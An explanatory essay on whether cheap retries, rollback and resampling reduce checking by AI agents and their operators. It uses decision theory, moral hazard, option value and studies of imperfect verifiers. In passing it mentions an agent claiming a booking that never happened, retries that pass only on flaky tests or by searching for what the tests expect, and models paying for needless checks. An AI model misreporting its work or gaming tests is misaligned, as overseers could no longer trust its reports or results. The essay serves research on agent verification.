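# Do cheap retries weaken an agent's incentive to verify before acting?

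## Retries, rollback and checking: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Its *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its permissions. An operator can look for mistakes before the agent acts, or let it act and then undo the action or have it try again if the result is bad. Software has made trying again quick and easy. This raises a question about incentives. Do models and their operators check less before acting if a first mistake has little consequence?

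For example, an operator might ask an online shop's coding agent to change the delivery charge in a settings file and then email the customers about the new price. The file is under version control, so a program such as Git keeps its earlier versions. The agent misplaces the decimal point and writes £45.00 instead of £4.50, first in the file and then in the email.

This hardly matters for the file, because someone notices, Git restores the previous version, and the agent edits it again. Returning to an earlier state is a *rollback*. The new edit is a *retry*, which means any further attempt at the same task or step after the first. The operator could also have asked at the outset for ten independent edits from the same instructions. This is *resampling*, which produces several outputs for the same input, none of them based on the others. Keeping the highest-scoring output is *best-of-n*.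 In the notation of *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), a model draws n responses y₁, …, yₙ to a problem x, a reward model gives each one a score r(x, yᵢ), and the response with the highest score becomes the answer.

Nobody can bring back the email. The shop can send a correction and refund the customers who paid too much. Both are *compensating actions*, new actions that offset an earlier one without erasing it. Now suppose the agent had also put every customer's address in the visible "To" line. A correction does nothing about that. Sending such an email is an *irreversible action*, one whose effects no available step can remove at acceptable cost. (The words about cost matter. The shop could ring four thousand people and ask them to delete the message, but no shop would, and some of them would have copied it already.)

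### What a rollback brings back

A rollback can restore the agent's record of the task, the world outside the agent, or both. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) formally separates the agent's epistemic state, which is its context, beliefs and accumulated information, from the world state, which is whatever its actions have changed outside. The epistemic state is data, so an operator can always cut it off at an earlier point, and the model then continues as if the later steps had never happened. The world state can be restored only if the particular action allows it. The paper leaves out the computing and time already used, which no rollback can recover. That is reasonable for its problem, which is how far back to go, but a measure of what a retry uses up should include both.

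According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, saves a checkpoint before each user prompt and has separate commands for restoring the conversation, the code, or both. Restoring the code undoes edits the agent made with its file-editing tools, but not changes it made only through a shell command such as sed.

Restoring only the conversation or only the environment creates new errors. If the operator rewinds the conversation after the agent has sent an email, the record no longer mentions the email, and the agent may well send it again. If the operator restores only the files, the agent keeps reading observations about files that have since changed back. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves both the conversation and the environment before every action. A language model reviews the work whenever the agent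 requests a rollback or a set number of steps has passed. If the reviewer judges that the current line of work has failed, the system returns to the latest checkpoint where the obstacle is absent. A separate memory outside the checkpoints keeps what the failed attempt revealed about the environment, but leaves out any claim about the current state. Such a retry is more useful than an independent new attempt because it starts with information from the failed one.

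### Classes of reversibility

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by what it takes to undo their effect on the world.

| Class | What undoing takes | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idempotent | Nothing, since the action leaves the world as it was | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | An action that is the exact inverse | Creating a file (delete it), setting a flag (unset it) |
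| Compensable | No inverse exists, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Sending an email (send a correction), booking a ticket (cancel for a fee) |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

"Idempotent" has a wider meaning in ordinary engineering. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, a design guide for software that spans several services, uses it for any operation whose outcome stays the same when it runs again. Whether a retry is safe depends on this property. An agent can safely set the delivery charge to £4.50 twice. But if it sends the email and the mail server delivers the messages without confirming in time, a retry sends every customer a second copy, even though the first attempt worked.

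Database researchers worked out compensation long before language models. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, describe a customer who returns goods. The sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list, so the shop can't simply restore its database to its state before the sale. It has to choose between a refund and store credit, and decide what to do about the supplier. Compensation leaves the database consistent, but not necessarily in the state it would have been in without the sale. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for engineers, points out that cancelling a flight may bring only a partial refund and that the compensating step can itself fail.

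Classifications of the email differ. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), and put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. They say a change can be exactly restored only if there is a full record of the earlier state, an actor can already write that state back without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The edit to the settings file can meet all three conditions, but the email fails the last one as soon as it arrives.

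Both labels are defensible because the right one depends on what the email contains. If it quotes a wrong price, a correction and a refund leave customers roughly where they would have been, but they can't undo the leak of an address list. An operator usually has to label the "send email" tool before knowing what the agent will write, which is a good reason to choose the stricter label. Even the file edit is reversible only under some conditions. If a colleague has since changed another line, restoring the old copy erases that change. This is one of several exceptions that Waghmare and Sufi found when they tested such labels.

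### Checking before and checking after

A *pre-action check* is effort spent looking for an error before an action takes effect, and an *after-the-fact check* is effort spent looking for it afterward. The same test can be both. If the agent runs the shop's test suite between editing the file and sending the email, the test is an after-the-fact check on the edit and a pre-action check on the email.

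Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* for checking an agent's actions afterwards wherever possible, because people find code hard to understand and can often judge the result of an action much more easily than the proposal for it. The GoEX system therefore lets the agent act and gives the user an undo command. Some actions can't be undone, and their example is an email after the first moments have passed. For these actions, they fall back on limiting the agent's permissions, so a user might let it read email but not send any.

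This seems right for the settings file. Someone who studies every proposed edit in advance spends time on errors that a test would expose a minute later and Git would remove, so skipping that study saves time without doing harm. The email, by contrast, needs checking before it is sent, and Microsoft advises engineers to place irreversible steps after all critical validations have succeeded. Between these two cases, the choice depends on how much effort a check takes and how much loss it prevents, a comparison that can be stated exactly using decision theory.

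### A retry needs a verifier

An agent that can retry easily still needs a check to establish that the first attempt failed, or to choose among several outputs. The *verifier* does this checking, and it can be a test suite, a program, a model or a person. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) lists majority votes and reward models among the usual choices, and points out that an answer can be right in one part and wrong in another, which a single score hides.

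Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured how much the benefit of repeated attempts depends on the verifier. A small language model answered 512 school mathematics questions 32 times each. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time, but accuracy rose to 77.2% when a perfect verifier picked the best of the 32. Hou then reversed some of the verifier's verdicts at random. Accuracy fell to 53.1% with a tenth of them reversed and to 21.1% with half reversed, about the same as for a single answer. A verifier that checked only whether the answer had the right format reached 21.3%.

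A 10% error rate is so harmful because wrong answers usually outnumber right ones. Suppose 3 of the 32 answers are right. The faulty verifier accepts about 2.7 of those 3, but also about 2.9 of the 29 wrong ones, so a random pick from the accepted answers is wrong about half the time. A wrong output that the verifier accepts is a *false positive*. With a settings file, a false positive means the agent never retries, because nothing signals that it needs to.

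A verifier that reads only the agent's own record of a task can approve work that never took place. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript of a task from its outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

### Counting first attempts and later ones

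*First-attempt accuracy*, or pass@1, is the share of tasks that a single output solves. *Pass@k* is the share that at least one of k independent outputs solves.

Suppose an agent has two tasks, an easy one that it gets right 90% of the time and a hard one that it gets right 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 50%. With five outputs per task, the chance of at least one right output is 1 − 0.1⁵ on the easy task, which is practically 1, and 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 on the hard one. So pass@5 is about 70%. (Working from the average alone would give 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, which is far too high. The extra attempts go mostly to waste on the easy task.)

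Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set out the standard way to estimate the number. They draw n outputs per task, count the c that are right, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The result is the share of possible selections of k outputs that include at least one right one. Codex, the early OpenAI model they tested, solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one output per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

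As Chen and colleagues note, pass@k is the score best-of-k would get with a verifier that already had the correct answer. It is therefore an upper limit on best-of-k. An improved version of Codex solved 77.5% of problems when unit tests were used to choose from a hundred outputs, and 44.5% when the chosen output was the one the model gave the highest average probability.

Pass@k also doesn't count any harm from failed outputs. That suits drafts of a settings file, which nobody sees until one passes. For emails to customers, a more useful measure is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which Anthropic writes as pass^k. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 42%.

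### Three meanings of "incentive"

Developers train many agents partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model produces an output, a checker gives it a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make rewarded outputs more likely. The checker may be a learned model of human preferences or, as in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a program that tests whether the output is correct. In the variant Hou used, the model answers each question eight times and the procedure compares each reward with the group's average. If two answers are right and get a reward of 1 while the other six get 0, the average is 0.25. The two right answers are above average, so they become more likely, and the six wrong ones become less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

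This procedure rewards checking only indirectly. A habit of rereading the recipient list becomes more common if outputs that include it get more reward than those that don't, which depends heavily on the scoring rule. If the reward is based on the best of eight outputs, or is the same for a right answer on the fifth attempt as on the first, a careful first attempt earns little extra. A trainer can encourage a careful first attempt with *per-turn decay*, a rule that gives less reward for a right answer the later it comes. "Incentive" here means reward pressure on a model in training, which need not be a motive. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that this kind of training shapes what a model does without making reward the model's goal.

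Once training is finished, an incentive is only information given to the model. The shop's operator can write in the agent's instructions that a wrong price will cost £10,000, but no reward follows and the model's parameters don't change. The only way to find out whether the stated cost has any effect is to see whether the agent checks more when that cost goes up.

The operator has incentives in the everyday sense. Operators pay for computing, delays, refunds and the time of whoever approves the emails, and they choose how many retries to allow and which actions need approval. These costs may have had no counterpart in the model's training. A trainer may have used a simulated mailbox that reset after every attempt, where the only consequence of a wrong email was a lost reward. The agent has no information that the shop pays for each refund unless someone includes it in the instructions.

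## Theory: when skipping the check is the better choice

A check before acting takes effort every time, but it only helps when the action would have been wrong. Its value depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how much harm an uncaught mistake does. Retries and rollbacks reduce that harm, so a sensible operator will often respond by checking less. This is worthwhile only if the effort saved outweighs the harm from the additional mistakes.

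### The decision rule

Suppose the shop's agent changes prices on the website, one product at a time. A change is wrong with probability e. A check beforehand costs c and finds a share s of the errors, and the agent corrects whatever the check finds. If an error gets through, then with probability u someone notices it and undoes it completely, and the shop pays only r, the cost of a retry. Otherwise customers order at the wrong price and the loss is L. On average, an uncaught error costs

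K = u·r + (1 − u)·L

Without the check, the expected loss on each change is e·K. With it, the shop pays c and still loses (1 − s)·e·K through the errors that the check misses. The check therefore pays when

s·e·K > c

Suppose a fifth of the changes are wrong (e = 0.2), and a £1 check finds 80% of the errors (s = 0.8). A retry costs £2, and an error that isn't undone costs £100. If the shop completely undoes every error (u = 1), K is £2 and the check saves 0.8 × 0.2 × £2 = £0.32, so it isn't worth £1. If the shop undoes 95% of errors, K rises to 0.95 × £2 + 0.05 × £100 = £6.90, and the check is worth making because it saves £1.10. The check breaks even at K = c/(s·e) = £6.25, where u is about 0.957.

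So skipping the check becomes the better choice when the shop can undo more than 19 errors in 20. "Nearly always reversible" is too vague to base a policy on, especially when losses are large. With L at £1,000, the shop could skip the check only if it undid at least 996 errors in a thousand.

The rule makes two simplifications. It treats correcting an error found in advance as free, which overstates the value of checking. If that correction costs f, the saving is only s·e·(K − f), and at u = 0.95 the check stops paying once f exceeds £0.65. The rule also assumes that the retry succeeds, which understates the value of checking. If an unchecked retry goes wrong as often as the first attempt, and its errors are as hard to notice, K must be divided by 1 − u·e. At u = 0.95 that raises K to £8.52, and the break-even rises to 0.969.

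### Noticing the error

The probability u covers both noticing an error and being able to undo it. Git gives the shop only the ability to undo. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checks before acting because errors can go unnoticed afterwards. A test can miss damage to code it doesn't cover, a reviewing model may overlook a subtle mistake, and no person can audit everything a fast agent does. The paper proposes blocking any action that the check can't verify. This sometimes blocks a valid action, but the agent learns of the refusal and can try again. Cheap retries can thus be a reason for more checking, because they reduce the harm from false alarms.

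Unnoticed errors also distort the operator's estimate of u. Say the agent makes 100 errors. The shop notices and undoes 90, but misses the other 10 because the customers who overpaid don't complain. The shop's log contains 90 errors and 90 successful rollbacks, so anyone who reads it will conclude that u is 1 and the check is worth £0.32, when u is 0.9 and the check is worth £1.89. Errors that an automatic verifier accepts are missing from the log in the same way. The shop therefore undervalues the check even though nobody has a bad incentive, and it could correct its estimate only by inspecting a sample of the changes that seemed fine.

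Noticing errors also costs money. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that supervising an agent less closely moves the checking work elsewhere. Someone has to decide in advance what the agent may do, the system has to keep evidence while it runs, and someone has to validate the result and repair the damage. Much of this cost falls on every action, whereas r arises only after an error.

Even so, monitoring can cost less than checking. Suppose it costs m per change and raises u from 0 to 1. Monitoring alone then costs m plus 0.2 × £2, or m + £0.40. The £1 check alone leaves 4% of changes wrong, and without monitoring each of those costs £100, so the total is £1 + 0.04 × £100 = £5. Monitoring is cheaper as long as m is below £4.60. Cases like this favour the GoEX approach of letting an agent act and then judging the result.

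### Checks that can't change the decision

The rule assumes that the agent does something different when a check finds a problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove that a check is worthless otherwise. If the agent will act whatever the result, its expected loss, averaged over the possible results, is the same as without the check, and the operator has also paid for the check.

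They consider an agent that remembers a shipping address from sixty days ago. Using it unchecked is fine for some routine printed documents, but the agent should confirm it before shipping something valuable. They also let the agent decline to act, at a cost, which adds a complication. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the address is wrong, a verifier that is right 80% of the time costs £1, and declining costs £10. Their model then gives the following:

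- If a wrong shipment would lose less than £26.25, the agent should ship without checking.
- Between £26.25 and £145, it should check, and ship only if the verifier confirms the address.
- Above £145, it should decline without checking. Even after a confirmation there is a 6% chance that the address is wrong, which is too much risk for the check to be worth buying.

An agent that checks less as the stakes rise may therefore be behaving sensibly, if it is declining to act instead. Anyone who measures how agents respond to stakes should count refusals as well as checks.

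Models also make the opposite mistake of buying checks that cost more than they save. In one scenario from *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), testing a junior source costs an archive team 0.30 but lowers the expected later loss by only 0.046. One model, Sol, skipped the test. The other six bought it, which raised the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. In 17 scenarios, neither available test could reduce later costs.

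### When someone else pays

Now suppose the shop pays for every retry but bears only 30% of L, because most customers who overpay never ask for a refund. At u = 0.95, an uncaught error costs the shop 0.95 × £2 + 0.05 × £30 = £3.40. The check is then worth only £0.54 to the shop, so the shop skips it, even though it is worth £1.10 to the shop and its customers together.

| Chance of complete undo (u) | Shop's share of L | Value of check to the shop | Value to everyone | Result when the check costs £1 |
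| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | £0.32 | £0.32 | Shop skips it and nobody loses by that |
| 0.95 | 100% | £1.10 | £1.10 | Shop checks |
| 0.95 | 30% | £0.54 | £1.10 | Shop skips a check worth making |
| 0.90 | 30% | £0.77 | £1.89 | Shop skips a check worth making |
| 0.80 | 30% | £1.22 | £3.46 | Shop checks |

If the shop bears 30% of the loss, the harmful range runs from u of about 0.85 to 0.957. Below that range, errors escape so often that even a shop with a small share of the loss wants to check. The problem is therefore worst where undo works well but not perfectly, as it does in much agent software. At u = 0.95, the shop would have to bear 87% of L to choose to check.

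Economists call this *moral hazard*, meaning that a party takes less care, or more risk, because someone else bears part of the loss. The term comes from insurance, where a cyclist with theft cover may not bother to buy a good lock. Not every drop in care is moral hazard. In the top row of the table, the shop skips the check because undo is complete, and it would do the same if it bore all of L. Counting checks alone would not distinguish this row from the one where customers lose money. An observer would also need to know u and who bears the loss.

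In Holmström's model of moral hazard in teams, an effort is worthwhile for the team if it adds more to joint output than it costs, but a member who receives only a share α of the output will make the effort only if α times that addition exceeds the cost. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned this into a text game. A model can answer its own question for a reward of 0.35, or give that up and pay k to find out which option in a partner's case is unsafe. In the controlled version, the partner follows a script and always makes good use of the warning. The team's success is worth 1 and the model receives a share α of it, so the check benefits the model only if α exceeds 0.35 + k.

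OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when α was just below that threshold and always did when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched close to it. But Opus still checked in 46.3% of the decisions where checking left it worse off, and Anthropic's Fable 5 did in 97.9%, although both models understood the payoffs. In some of their stated reasons, they mentioned the loss and put the partner's safety first. This doesn't seem to be a fixed trait, because Fable 5 checked in only 5.6% of cases when models played the whole game with one another and checking cost 0.15. Malenfant also spelled out the payoffs in the prompt, which a shop's operator may not do.

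For firms, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, derive a continuous version of the same result. In simplified notation, a firm chooses a verification budget B to minimise

C(B) + ℓ·(1 − τ)·(1 − v(B))·A

Here C(B) is the cost of verification, A is the amount of work agents do, v(B) is the share of that work the firm can verify, τ measures how well aligned the agents are, and ℓ is the degree to which the firm pays for unverified failures. The firm spends on verification until another pound would save less than a pound of liability. Its budget rises with ℓ and A and falls as τ improves. The fall as τ improves is harmless because better agents need less checking, just as a lower e makes the shop's check less valuable. If the budget falls because ℓ is lower, that is moral hazard, and at ℓ = 0 the budget drops to the feasible minimum. This result is theoretical and doesn't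 establish how strongly real firms respond to liability.

### Rollback as insurance

A service that undoes agents' mistakes works much like insurance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls for such services, similar to the way banks void fraudulent payments. But it warns that readily available rollbacks could weaken developers' incentives to build good oversight tools and users' incentives to monitor their agents. Whoever runs the rollback service would then bear the consequences of the missing oversight.

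This can happen even when every error is fully undone. Suppose u = 1 but a rollback costs £10 in staff time. The check now saves 0.16 × £10 = £1.60 and is worth making. If the service doesn't charge for rollbacks, the user saves nothing by checking and so doesn't check. As a remedy, Chan and colleagues suggest insurance terms such as premiums, deductibles (the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays) and co-payments (a share of each claim). In this example, a charge of just over £6.25 per rollback would make the user check. A flat premium wouldn't encourage checking, because the user pays it either way. The premium would have to depend on the user's record or on how carefully the user checks. That requires the service to see what the user does, and *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) accordingly treats insurers who can observe care separately from those who can't.

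Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, make a more specific prediction about developers, who choose how confident an agent must be about what the user wants before it acts without asking. Developers already have a reason to set the required confidence low, because frequent questions annoy users and teach them to approve everything. If the system quietly reverses wrong guesses, developers can set it lower still, while others pay for the extra computing and bear the remaining risk. Bhatia and Neuman call this a hypothesis and have not measured it. They note that researchers still dispute the corresponding effect in road safety, where drivers with seat belts or better brakes may take more risks.

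Bhatia and Neuman also worry that easy rollback of some steps will change how people treat the steps that can't be rolled back. Under the decision rule, this could happen without anyone becoming careless. Suppose 95% of an agent's actions are file edits with u = 1, and 5% are actions with u = 0.5. The check is worth £0.32 on an edit and £8.16 on one of the others, for an average of £0.71 per action. If the check costs £1, an operator who sets a single policy for all actions will skip it everywhere, even on the actions where it is worth £8.16. Bhatia and Neuman recommend tying the confidence threshold mainly to how reversible an action is, which would prevent this.

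Their other remedy is to permanently lower an agent's reputation for every rollback it makes necessary, even if the undo was complete. They compare this to the records that airlines keep of near misses. Such a record is useful because it helps an operator estimate e, but a penalty is riskier. If each rollback in the original example, with u = 1 and r = £2, cost the shop an extra £5 in lost reputation, the shop would start paying £1 for a check that prevents £0.32 of real loss.

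### The value of keeping options open

The decision rule compares checking now with acting now. Often the agent can also take a reversible step, see what happens, and commit later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, worked out the value of this option. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will choose irreversible projects too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

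The same mistake is easy to make with the shop's price email. Suppose the price has a 0.8 probability of being right, and telling customers a day early is worth £50. The email itself is worth £200 if the price is right and costs £1,000 if it is wrong. Sending it now has an expected value of £50 + 0.8 × £200 − 0.2 × £1,000 = £10. Never sending it is worth nothing, so a planner who considers only those two choices will send it.

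But the shop could put the new price on the website today, where it can change it in a minute, and send the email tomorrow if nobody has found a mistake. If a day is enough to expose any error, waiting is worth 0.8 × £200 = £160. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. The value of keeping the option open is

E[max(send, don't send)] − max(E[send], E[don't send])

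where E stands for the expected value. The left-hand term is what the shop gets if it decides after learning the truth, and the right-hand term is what it gets if it decides beforehand. Here they are £160 and £0. The difference can never be negative, because a decision-maker with more information can always make the choice it would have made without it.

This argument supports waiting only if the shop will learn something by doing so. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, stresses that delay gains nothing when it can't resolve the uncertainty. An irreversible action can also be the right choice. If early news were worth more than £200 to the shop, it would be right to send the email at once despite the risk.

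The argument also no longer holds if the action is fully reversible. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* shows that uncertainty has no effect on when a firm should make an investment it can completely reverse. The firm just compares this period's revenue with this period's cost of capital. An agent editing a file under version control is in roughly the same position and has no reason to delay.

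### Trying as a form of checking

In the email example, the shop learned about the price by waiting while the website was live, but sometimes information comes only from acting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, discuss oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. The case for taking some of an action is stronger if nothing else can provide the information. Fisher and Hanemann also ask whether acting is the only way to find out and how much of the action is needed, and both questions apply equally to agents. A shop that wants to know how its email looks in a customer's inbox has to send one, but it can send it to a colleague.

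A serious objection to the worry about cheap retries is that trying an action can be the easiest way to check it, so an agent that fails and tries again has not necessarily skipped its checks. *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994) found this in people playing Tetris, a video game in which players rotate falling blocks to fit them together. Players often turned a block to see how it would fit, because that was quicker and more reliable than rotating it in their heads. If they turned it too far, they could easily correct it with another turn. In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh found that players later undid a larger share of their moves as they improved. Later research with a wider range of players found that such moves become rarer with expertise, so undone moves are not a reliable sign of either skill or carelessness.

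The decision rule can also compare a trial with an ordinary check. Suppose that reading through a proposed price change costs £1 and finds 80% of errors, as before, while loading it into a copy of the website and placing a test order costs £0.20 and finds 95%. At u = 0.95, reading saves a net £0.10 and the trial saves £1.11. Even at u = 1, where reading isn't worth it, the trial saves a net £0.18. Even if an agent failed five times in the copy before changing the real site, customers would be safer than if a person had read one careful proposal, so a charge on each failure would discourage the better method.

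This works only if the trial's effects stay inside the copy and the trial reveals the error. A test order will show a delivery charge of £45.00, but an automatic test won't flag it unless someone has set the expected charge to £4.50. Some errors also disappear when the action is scaled down to make it safe. If the agent is about to put four thousand addresses in the visible "To" line, a test email to one colleague will show only one address and look normal.

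## Measurements of repeated sampling with imperfect verifiers

Suppose the shop asks its agent to rewrite the code that calculates delivery charges. A program runs the shop's tests on each attempt and requests another until one passes. The model no longer needs to check its own attempts, because the tests do that, and a careless attempt that fails them wastes only some computing. The quality of the final code therefore depends less on how carefully the model worked and more on which errors the tests miss.

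Researchers have measured repeated sampling with imperfect verifiers in detail, nearly always with a model whose parameters stay fixed. The model has no information about how many attempts will follow, so the prospect of more attempts can't affect how carefully it checks its answers. These measurements show how much retries help an operator and how often wrong answers get past the verifier, but testing whether retries make a model careless would take an experiment that changes the model, such as training it for pass@k.

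### The first large measurements

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew as many as 10,000 samples per problem and recorded how the share of problems solved by at least one sample (pass@k) grew. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model also solved more issues for less money than single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.6% for $10.80 in total, compared with 26.7% for $51).

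Choosing the right answer was harder. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of problems with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues used majority votes and reward models to pick the final answer, the best success rate rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same increase in samples.

Brown and colleagues found two problems with using software tests as verifiers. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had "flaky" tests, which can pass a solution on one run and fail it on the next. Some solutions depended on the order of a Python set, which can vary between runs, so they passed only on lucky runs, and every retry is another chance of a lucky run. In CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Often the problem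 allowed several outputs but the tests accepted only one, so retrying becomes partly a search for the output the tests expect.

Another weakness of the 56% figure is that the same tests both accepted and scored the solutions, so any wrong solution that passed counted as a success.

### A verifier that accepts 2% of wrong answers

Suppose the shop's tests accept every correct version of the delivery code and 2% of the wrong ones. If 5% of attempts are correct, a thousand attempts contain 50 correct versions and 950 wrong ones. The tests accept all 50 correct versions and 19 wrong ones, so about 28% of the accepted versions are wrong. If only 1% of attempts are correct, the tests accept 10 correct versions and about 20 wrong ones, so about 66% are wrong.

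The tests are equally good in both cases. Papers use "false-positive rate" for both the 2% and the 28% or 66%, and an operator who mistakes the first for the second will think the tests are far safer than they are.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give the general result for an agent that retries until the verifier accepts something. Let a be the probability that an attempt is right and accepted, and b the probability that it is wrong and accepted. Then

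share of accepted answers that are wrong = b/(a + b)

average number of attempts = 1/(a + b)

In the example, the agent needs an average of about 14.5 attempts when 5% of attempts are right and 33.6 when 1% are. Errors also add up over a long task. If each accepted step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 50-step task has a 39% chance of containing at least one error.

Most operators set a limit on attempts. For a limit of N, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the probability of ending with a right answer:

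a/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)ᴺ]

With 1% of attempts right, this gives the following results.

| Attempts allowed | Ends with a right answer | Ends with a wrong answer | Nothing accepted | Right answer if the verifier were perfect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 97.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 17.3% | 73.9% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 31.9% | 63.2% | 4.9% | 63.4% |

With ten attempts, the shop gets almost as many right answers as it would with a perfect verifier, so a trial with a small limit could fail to show that success can never rise above 34%. By then the chance of ending with a wrong answer has grown from 2% to 17%, and at a hundred attempts it is 63%. More attempts mostly lead the shop to accept a wrong answer where it would otherwise have accepted none. This is worse for the shop, because when nothing passes, somebody at least knows that the code still needs work.

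### When another attempt does more harm than good

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested repeated sampling with an imperfect verifier on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks that also exist in extended versions with many more tests. The original tests served as the verifier, and the extended tests determined whether an accepted solution was correct. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, with at least 200 attempts per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

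The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted solutions were wrong. For several models, accepted solutions were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries can raise these models to GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a value of 1 to each correct solution the verifier accepted and a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 to each wrong one it accepted. They treated computing as free and scored a task with no accepted solution as 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, meaning the operator would do better not to use the model at all.

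Later attempts are riskier than early ones on real tasks because those tasks vary in difficulty. The model solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so the ones left are mostly hard. The shop example had no such variation, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong stayed at 66% however many attempts the shop allowed.

Stroebl and colleagues also built a simple model of this, with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. An attempt is right 87% of the time on an easy task and 13% on a hard one, and the tests accept every right solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working it through:

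- Of the solutions accepted on the first attempt, 16% are wrong.
- If the tests reject the first attempt, there is an 83% chance that the task is hard. Of the solutions accepted on the second attempt, 42% are wrong.
- After two rejections, the chance that the task is hard is 97%, and 58% of the solutions accepted on the third attempt are wrong.

If accepting a wrong solution does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, a second attempt is worth making because it has a 26% chance of producing a right solution and a 19% chance of producing a wrong one that the verifier accepts. For a third attempt, those chances are 15% and 21%, so the operator should stop after two. If accepting a wrong solution does twice as much harm, the operator should stop after one.

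Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model made before the verifier accepted an answer, then asked human experts to regrade the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% wrong after two attempts, 35% after three or four, and 49% after five to eight. Some of these may be right answers reached by bad reasoning, which Rao and colleagues call lucky guesses. Language models that regraded the answers also found more errors after more attempts, but far fewer in total. One of them marked 12.6% wrong after five to eight attempts.

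The limit of five attempts may not apply generally. The share of wrong solutions rose steeply with more attempts for some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command families, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also assumed how harmful wrong solutions are, without measurements from real deployments. The extended tests are imperfect too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an inspection of MBPP solutions that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, and only about half of these solutions were actually wrong.

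Current models also get many more tasks right the first time. If 95% of attempts are right and the verifier accepts 2% of wrong ones, only about one accepted answer in a thousand is wrong. Accepted answers are therefore most likely to be wrong on tasks that a model keeps failing, where an automatic retry loop also makes the most attempts.

### Adding more checks

An operator might respond by checking each answer twice and accepting it only if both checks pass. If the checks make mistakes independently, this cuts the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 66% to 4% in the 1% case, though it raises the average number of attempts from 34 to 96. But rerunning the same deterministic tests gives the same result, and different language models used as judges tend to make the same mistakes.

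Iyengar measured how much overlap in judges' mistakes limits the benefit of extra judgments. On 500 problems from MATH, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority vote over nine calls to a judge, instead of one call, raised the acceptance of right answers by 2.6% and of wrong answers by 5.2%, and overall success hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and with 64 samples the nine calls raised success by 4.8 percentage points. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

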